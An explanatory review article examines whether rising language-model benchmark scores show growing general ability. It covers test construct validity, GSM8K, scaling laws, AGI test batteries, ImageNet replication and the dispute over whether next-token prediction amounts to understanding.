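# Do AI benchmark gains show general capability? Test validity and the dispute over token prediction and understanding

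## What benchmarks measure, how language models are trained, and what makes a test valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are the usual way to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers, journalists and buyers tend to read those scores as measurements of abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and intelligence. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), AI researchers mostly report results as if a score and an ability were the same thing.

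Suppose a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a mathematics test of 1,000 questions. On balance, 200 more of its answers match the key. Whether the model has become better at mathematics, at reasoning in general, or only at questions of that sort is an inference, and people who agree about the 200 answers can disagree completely about it.

Safety decisions depend on whether tests are valid. Developers weigh test results when they decide what to release, and Kearns points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A test that doesn't measure the ability it claims to measure can let a dangerous model through or hold back a harmless one.

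### What a benchmark consists of

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and analyzed each in the same terms. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark's makers want to measure, the task is what the model does, and the metric turns the results into a number. The makers then use that number to support a claim about the phenomenon.

Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from the AI company OpenAI. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning. For the task, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write about 8,500 word problems and set aside 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four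 batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 gives each person six.

The metric is exact match, so a program gives credit only if the model's final answer agrees with the key. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on a marker's judgment, but it ignores everything before the final answer. A model that multiplied where it should have added, then made a second error that cancelled the first, would get full marks. Cobbe and colleagues labelled sample solutions by their final answers to train a second model as a checker, and they acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

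Solving grade-school word problems does not by itself show that a model can reason, but benchmark makers often draw that inference. On OpenAI's website, Cobbe and his co-authors, who created GSM8K, described grade-school mathematics as an "ideal testbed" for skills needed in "developing more general AI". Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when its scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning.

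In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results on this test and estimated that reaching 80% just by training bigger models on their data would take 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That is about 57,000 times the size of their largest model. By early 2025 leading models scored around 95%, and none was anywhere near that large. Much of the improvement came from changes in how developers train models and how people run them.

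### How a language model is trained and run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". The list of possible tokens is fixed before training begins. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the list, the model's estimate of the probability that it comes next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

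One token at a time sounds like a severe limit, but in principle it costs nothing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model with exactly the right probabilities for each next token would therefore also have the right probabilities for entire documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from this equivalence. Real models only approximate those probabilities, so researchers have to investigate how much of the long-range structure of text the models capture.

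The first stage of training, which developers call pretraining, uses a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, if the text "96 cookies among 16 people makes" is followed by "6", a model that gave "6" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that gave it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is poor at following instructions.

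All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. The loss is commonly the same as in pretraining, so the model is still learning to predict the next token, but on more carefully chosen text.

Developers then train the model on a different objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers usually include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a more direct method, because a program can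 check whether the final answer is right or the code runs. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that pass more likely.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, stresses that this second method, reinforcement learning, reshapes attempts a model already makes and "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". A higher score after such training may therefore partly reflect a model doing reliably what it could already do occasionally. That is a real improvement, and for many users the one that matters, but it is different from acquiring a skill the model lacked.

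Models also do better when they write out their work. Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to write a full solution before its answer, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. A model of the same size trained to give the answer straight away solved 5.2%. Writing out the work could help because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an intermediate result such as "96 cookies" is already in the input when the model has to divide. Developers now train models to do this, and so-called reasoning models may write out long working before they answer.

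The common description of language models as next-token predictors is correct about how current models produce output. Even after extensive post-training, a model still generates one token at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. As a description of training, it covers only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, there is no "real" next token to predict. The reward depends on the answer, and the resulting probabilities no longer estimate what a human writer would have put next but are closer to a policy for choosing what to write.

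The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts "next-token prediction" as a description of the mechanism but objects when people use it as a complete account of what a system can do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), a philosophical paper, supports this objection with a comparison. Calling the same system a mere number cruncher would describe its operations accurately but leave out the objective that makes sense of them. The paper claims that calling it "just" a next-token predictor leaves something out too. The argument shows that a low-level description need not be the only true one, but not which higher-level description, if any, fits a particular model.

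A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around the model that sets its memory, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. Few people now use a model without one. Liu gives the popular formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, say for a literature search, the harness runs the search, pastes the result into the text and lets the model continue. The model is still producing tokens throughout, but some of them set off actions.

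A harness can have a large effect. Liu compared models with and without specialised harnesses on research problems in mathematics. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof in its ordinary web interface. GPT-5.5 produced an essentially correct one in 44 minutes using a harness called Rethlas, which pairs an agent that writes proofs with another that checks them. Liu is involved in building such systems, and the cases were selected, so they do not give a success rate. The web interface also supplies tools such as search and code execution, so the comparison was closer to one harness against another. This strengthens the point that a score reflects the model and its harness together.

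Whether a model seems to be getting better or worse at mathematics can depend on how many guesses the test allows. Cobbe and colleagues counted the problems a model solved on its first guess and those it solved at least once in 100 guesses. As they trained the model for longer on the same problems, the first count kept rising while the second fell.

### Constructs, and the evidence that a test measures one

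Psychologists faced the problem of saying what a test measures long before language models existed. They use the term "construct" for an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. In the founding paper on constructs, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

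"This model answers 95% of GSM8K correctly" reports a test result, while "This model can reason mathematically" attributes a general ability to the model. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for the second kind of statement. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Whether GSM8K is valid therefore depends on what its scores are taken to show. A score of 95% may be good evidence that a model can solve school arithmetic word problems but weak evidence that it can plan an experiment.

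Several kinds of evidence bear on an interpretation of a test score. The weakest is face validity, which is whether the test appears to measure what it is meant to measure. GSM8K has face validity because its problems look like multi-step mathematics. But appearances are a poor guide, as a test of social bias described below shows.

Content validity is how well a test's questions cover the subject it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define the full set of questions that would count, then sample from it systematically. For GSM8K, that set might be "word problems that need a few steps of elementary arithmetic", and its makers tried to avoid problems that differ only in surface detail. The same questions cover little of mathematics as a whole, since they include almost no geometry and no proofs. Many benchmark makers use whatever questions are available, and Bean and colleagues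 found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew exclusively on readily available sets.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing tests with one another. If two tests measure the same construct, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and that agreement is called convergent evidence. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on MATH should be above average on FrontierMath. But if MATH agreed just as closely with a geography quiz, its agreement with FrontierMath would not be evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. A test should agree less closely with tests of other constructs, and this weaker agreement is called discriminant evidence.

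Current benchmarks often lack discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched each other, so on these results the two labels do not identify two separately measurable abilities. The method can detect a difference where one exists. It clearly separated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests from tests of whether it refuses harmless ones, and models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. However, the team had to assign the labels itself because benchmark makers describe their constructs loosely. A single broad ability behind most of the scores could also produce the overlap between reasoning and knowledge, and the team did not remove its influence.

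Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance outside the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer may care about a block-manipulation test if it predicts good work, even with no interest in the skill itself. The equivalent for a language model would be a coding benchmark whose scores predict how often engineers accept the model's changes to their software.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard to predict scores on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work. For 96 model configurations with complete results, Zhu predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven tests. Several statistical dimensions together predicted the scores somewhat better than one overall index did, but Zhu found no separate dimension for the economic benchmarks. The advantage was small and reversed under a different family of prediction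 methods, and the study predicted test scores rather than performance in a job. Even so, it shows that a benchmark can look redundant by one standard of evidence while the scores contain information that a single index discards.

Bean and colleagues found evidence of validity in 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed. They counted generously, accepting even an argument that the tasks resemble real ones.

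### Two ways for a test to miss its construct

Messick named two threats to validity, and most complaints about AI benchmarks are versions of one or the other.

A test suffers from construct underrepresentation when it leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues point out that success on those problems would not predict success with larger numbers, where language models have struggled. The omission hardly matters for human contestants, since anyone who can solve a problem with small numbers can usually solve it with large ones. Tests designed for people rely on such links between skills, which may not hold for language models.

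Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which something other than the ability being tested affects the score. It can lower scores when a test demands a particular format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the Bean review require answers in a structured data format such as JSON, and a model that could otherwise answer correctly may get the format wrong. It can also raise scores, as in Messick's example of a reading test that uses a passage some candidates already know well. The counterpart for language models is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data.

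Desai and colleagues studied what predicts whether two benchmarks rank models alike, and found that a shared format for answering and scoring was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared construct (0.275 against 0.138 in their regression). They also examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it misreads the passage, and BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A company could therefore improve its model's reasoning, see BBQ accuracy rise, and conclude in good faith that it had made the model fairer.

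What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic errors were obscuring the reasoning they wanted to measure. That seems right for a test of reasoning, but it would invalidate a test of whether a model can do arithmetic.

### Accuracy, ability and understanding

The most common mistake in arguments about benchmarks is to treat three separate questions as one: whether the score is accurate, whether the benchmark measures the ability it is named for, and whether having that ability amounts to understanding.

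Accuracy is the most tractable of them, but it is less certain than it looks. The paper that introduced GSM8K includes a sample problem in which Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 of the 36 sodas, leaving 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total drunk and gives 11, so a model that answered 14 would be marked wrong under exact-match scoring. GSM8K's creators estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reviewed a sample and estimated that about 5% of the questions were faulty, including one that starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.

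With leading models scoring about 95%, faults on that scale make the last few points nearly impossible to interpret. However, after removing the bad questions from fifteen older benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found that the models of January 2025 still made real mistakes on most of the benchmarks, some on very easy questions.

Benchmark scores also depend partly on chance, because the makers might have picked other questions. On 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so chance could easily explain a one-point gain but is very unlikely to explain a gain of 20 points. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the Bean review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

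Someone can accept that a score is accurate and still deny that it measures the ability the test is named for. They might agree that the 200 extra answers are correct but attribute them to familiarity with the type of question. All the evidence about convergence, discrimination and prediction bears on this dispute, and none of it requires a view about minds.

It is equally coherent to hold that a model can reliably solve new multi-step problems, even in unfamiliar wording, but does not understand them, because it has no grasp of what a cookie is or what it means to share one. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. He thinks current models have a good deal of the first within limited domains and none of the second. Others reject this distinction. Some hold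 that using information appropriately across enough tasks is all that understanding could be, and others that the word means nothing without a connection to the world. A higher benchmark score can't settle which view is right, because people who hold different views may all predict the same answers from the model.

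## The view that rising scores show a growing general ability

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a strong version of this view. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that as developers add computing power and training tasks, their models get "predictably better" at almost every measurable cognitive skill. He added that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Models have since solved many such problems.

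This view does not require any single benchmark to be a good test, because it is based on many scores rising together. One test may contain errors, and another may have leaked into the training data. But if the same models improve at school mathematics, reading, programming and general knowledge, a growing general ability is a simple explanation. Kearns makes the related point that many flawed mathematics tests, taken together, should give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them.

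### Scaling laws and broad improvement

Developers did not design the first large language models for most of the tests now given to models. Kearns gives the usual explanation for why the models improved on them anyway. Internet text covers nearly every subject, and much of it records the results of human thinking, such as political arguments, worked mathematics and historical facts. A model that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at producing those results. Many language tasks can be written as a question followed by its answer, so a model can attempt them by continuing the text. In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues reported that larger models trained on internet text seemed to do better across a wide range of such tasks.

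Neural scaling laws are the main evidence that this improvement is orderly. They are formulas that relate a model's size and the amount of its training data to its loss, or prediction error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in more common notation is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results.

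If both exponents were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the A term but leave the B term unchanged, so a developer would have to increase the data as well. The computing power needed for training is proportional to N times D. If a developer divides it optimally between parameters and data, the loss above E is proportional to computing power raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.15 in this example. Halving that part of the loss would take about 100 times the computing power. Developers have been willing to pay for such increases. According to data Kearns takes from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years before 2017 and has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since.

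The scaling laws have needed correction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Amodei, concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had trained several large models on too little text.

A scaling law of this kind predicts loss on text similar to the training text. It has no term for mathematical reasoning or any other specific ability, and attempts to predict test scores from loss often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

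That result counts against Amodei's claim that models improve "predictably" more than against the claim that they improve, since a sudden jump is still an improvement. Some of the irregularity came from the experimental set-up rather than the models. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study's data but followed a clean trend in another's.

There is better evidence for a link between loss and ability. Lourie, Cho and their co-authors report an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss have equal abilities, even when they differ in size and design. Rival companies use different data, so equal loss would not show that their models are equally able. They also post-train their models, and a formula for pretraining loss does not cover post-training.

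### Test batteries modelled on human intelligence

The scaling argument does not define the general ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to define it in *A Definition of AGI*. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To score AI systems against this definition, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with sixteen broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones such as smell and touch, and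 defined ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 points, so a perfect total is 100%.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From missing letters to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit alone can't solve | 0 | 7 |
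| Working memory | Holding and changing information briefly | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
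| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points divide further among narrow abilities. Retrieval, for instance, includes 4 points for not making things up, and both models scored zero on these. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never fought there.

GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 and improved in seven of the ten domains, which is consistent with the view that general ability is growing. However, a third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Memory storage, retrieval and speed did not improve.

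OpenAI has released stronger models since these scores were reported, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its machine scores from the 2025 paper.

The total also depends on how one combines the domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) discusses the simple average, which lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give both models zero because neither scored anything on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could reach 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

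*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a battery with stricter rules. It also lists ten faculties, but it includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and leaves out speed, partly because speed depends on hardware. It calls for private test questions, outside auditors and several formats for each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, and a system's score would be the percentage of those people it beats.

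The framework doesn't yet show that any general ability has grown, because the paper profiles only imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When DeepMind published the framework in March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

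The main objection to both projects is that a battery is only as valid as the tests in it. Kearns's point about combining many measurements answers part of this objection, since unrelated errors tend to cancel out, but errors that push every score in the same direction remain. If a developer has trained a model on practice questions for all ten domains, all ten scores and their total will be too high.

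The theory behind the battery does not remove this problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines competing definitions of AGI, credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing the ten domains in advance, so nobody can declare success on a favourable few. But it holds that the later choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight them need their own justification, separate from the theory of human abilities. It also notes that the battery covers many domains but doesn't require a system to carry an ability over to new conditions. A model could in principle score well in every domain and still fail when the questions change.

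Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Their battery therefore specifies tasks and lets graders choose the best tests available. This makes the battery harder to train for, but two graders can give the same model different total scores.

### Rankings that hold when scores do not

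Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, defends them on more modest grounds. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that scores transfer badly from one test to another, but models often keep the same ranking.

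The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the leading test during the 2010s of whether a program could identify what a picture shows. Researchers tuned their models against the same public images for years, and many suspected the models had adapted to those particular images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new version of the ImageNet test to see whether models would score as well on it. They collected 10,000 new images from the same photo-sharing website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

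Yet the order of the models hardly changed. Their results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. AlexNet, an influential early network, scored 56.5% on the old images and 44.0% on the new. The best later model scored 82.9% and 72.2%, an improvement of 26.4 points on the images researchers had used for years and 28.2 on images that had played no part in developing the models. If the later models had mostly adapted to the old test, their lead over AlexNet should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the original scores by keeping only the easiest ones.

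Hardt adds that researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which is the same size as ImageNet but as different as they could make it in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Language models did not follow this pattern. The ImageNet models had learned from the same training images, while each language-model developer chooses its own text and often keeps it secret. A weaker model may rank higher because it had more practice at the kind of question on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the test's own questions. To correct for it, they gave every model the same practice before testing. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that old and new models then followed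 the same scaling law on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. This supports the idea that scale drives improvement, but it also suggests that newer models' advantage over older ones of the same scale came from practice.

Hardt sees two further problems. Leaderboards often merge many tests into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can then change the order at the top. As models become more capable than the people who mark their answers, developers use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own answers.

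Benchmarks rank models much more similarly when every model first gets the same training for each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on the same examples for each benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it.

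The study also found that, among models that had only been pretrained, those that better predicted text written in 2025, after their release, usually did better on the benchmarks once all had practised (tau = 0.78). This bears on the scaling argument because it suggests that better prediction goes with something that helps on many tests. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and the benchmark rankings reflect performance after practice, which may differ from what a user gets.

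Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show which quality puts one model above another. After equal practice, a model's position on the main dimension behind the scores rose with the computing power used in its pretraining, and Kearns warns that the "capabilities" researchers extract from tables of scores are often stand-ins for model size. Larger models may score higher because they are more able in general, in which case size is not a rival explanation, but the ranking can't confirm this. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, so part of what they share could be skill at multiple-choice questions. A ranking also doesn't show how able the models are, since a class of students can finish in the same order in every exam and all fail.

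### Findings that would count against the view

New questions written to an old benchmark's specification could directly contradict the view if newer models lost far more accuracy on them than older models did. The slope of new-test accuracy against old-test accuracy would then fall well below 1, and much of the apparent progress would be specific to the old questions. The claim of broad improvement would also be doubtful if loss on varied text kept falling while scores rose only on the kinds of test that developers train for.

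The argument from rankings would fail if the largest models, after equal practice, still ranked very differently from one test to another. A battery's total score would mean little if models that gained ten points did no better on unfamiliar tasks from the same domains. It would also be hard to say that a general ability had grown if higher-scoring models were no better at work outside the tests.

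## The view that scores support only narrower claims

Many researchers accept that scores are rising on almost every test but reject the conclusion that a general ability is growing. They hold that a score is evidence about the kind of task in the test, and that broader claims need more evidence. Someone can hold this view and still believe that current models are extremely capable, because the disagreement is about what benchmarks can show.

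*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for this view. Its title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outdoors.

A benchmark for general ability contains a finite number of items that particular people collected at a particular time from particular sources. That does little harm if the makers can define the full set of questions they care about and sample from it, as GSM8K's makers roughly could. But nobody can define the full set of questions that would test language understanding, so nobody can show that a selection represents it.

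One of the main cases Raji and colleagues discuss is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 benchmark that combines nine English tasks. In one, a model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether two questions mean the same thing. Each task may be a fair test of what it covers, but the average score measures performance only on those nine tasks.

Benchmark names encourage people to read scores as evidence of general ability. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* gives the examples of WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which are presented as tests of common-sense reasoning. In the article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns that when an AI system beats people on a test named after a general ability, it has not necessarily beaten them at that ability.

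On its own, the argument from finite data would also count against every exam that people sit, since those are finite too. A driving test covers a few kilometres of road, yet it is decent evidence of how someone will drive elsewhere, because in people the skills it tests usually go with the skills it leaves out. The argument does show that inferring an ability from a sample of performance needs separate support. Psychologists have disagreed for seventy years about what that support should be.

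### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers should start by stating a theory, which they called a nomological network. The network relates observations to each other, constructs to observations, and constructs to each other. These relations can be statistical tendencies or strict laws. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and it is scientifically acceptable only if some of the network's relations involve observations.

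Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with a test of anxiety. A correlation with sweating palms alone could not show whether the test measures anxiety or academic ambition. They therefore suppose that it also correlates at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. A theory of anxiety fits all of these results, while a theory of academic ambition would have predicted a link with career aims, so the negligible correlations are as important as the high ones. Even so, they hold that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

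Messick instead located validity in the interpretation of a score, an approach the measurement researcher Michael Kane later refined. On their account, someone who uses a test should write out the argument that leads from the answers to the decision and find evidence for each step. Suppose a school wants to buy an AI tutor because the model behind it scored 95% on GSM8K. The school is assuming that the marking was accurate, that the model would do about as well on other questions of this kind, that a model with this skill can explain arithmetic to a ten-year-old, and that pupils will be better off with the tutor. Contamination would undermine the inference to other questions even if the marking was perfect. The inference from solving problems to explaining them is the weakest, and testing the model on more word problems would not strengthen it.

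Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) gave a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand, and would do so even if nobody had a theory connecting temperature with anything else. They concluded that validation research should study how an attribute produces the answers, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

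These differences affect what researchers would do after a model gains 20 points on a mathematics test. Followers of Cronbach and Meehl would check whether its scores on related tests had moved as their theory predicts. Borsboom and his co-authors would ask what change in the model produced the extra right answers. Kane would first ask how people planned to use the result.

### The case for a network, and the objections

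The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks the oldest of these accounts suits language models best. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Freiesleben objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than to behave in ways people associate with reasoning. Research on the inside of models has so far mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. A strict follower of Borsboom might therefore have to stop talking about measuring reasoning in models. Freiesleben considers that too restrictive, because people find words like "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do.

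He objects that Messick and Kane's account helps people defend a conclusion but gives them little help in deciding what reasoning is. It also makes validity depend on so many things, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to say where anyone has established it. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them.

Freiesleben uses reasoning to illustrate a procedure in which researchers settle on a network before they write any questions. He suggests the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used for their battery. In that theory, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence or drawing a conclusion from a syllogism. The theory also describes how reasoning relates to other abilities, such as working memory.

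The researchers then build a benchmark for each narrow task. They check that its questions cover the task and that its scores agree with those from an independently built benchmark for the same task. If the scores will be used to make forecasts, the researchers also check those forecasts. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, they compare reasoning scores with scores for other abilities across many models. Freiesleben's example network predicts a positive correlation with working memory and none with emotional intelligence. If the results don't match the predictions, the researchers revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat the process.

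Researchers can easily run fifty benchmarks on the same models, whereas a psychologist would struggle to get the same thousand volunteers to sit fifty tests.

Yet Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown. Models are easier to test than people, which removes one obstacle, but researchers still need a theory on which to base the network.

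Borsboom and his co-authors raised a deeper objection, that a web of relations can rarely pick out a psychological term unambiguously and that correlations, however large, are never enough to show what a test measures. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks may have been too simple, and that models make richer ones possible. He adds that if a real cause lies behind the scores, it will leave systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary for validity. This answers only part of the objection, because a benchmark that fits the network has passed one test of its validity but may still measure something else that produces the same correlations.

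A failed prediction does not show whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben advises doubting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but a determined researcher could follow this advice for years without giving up a mistaken theory.

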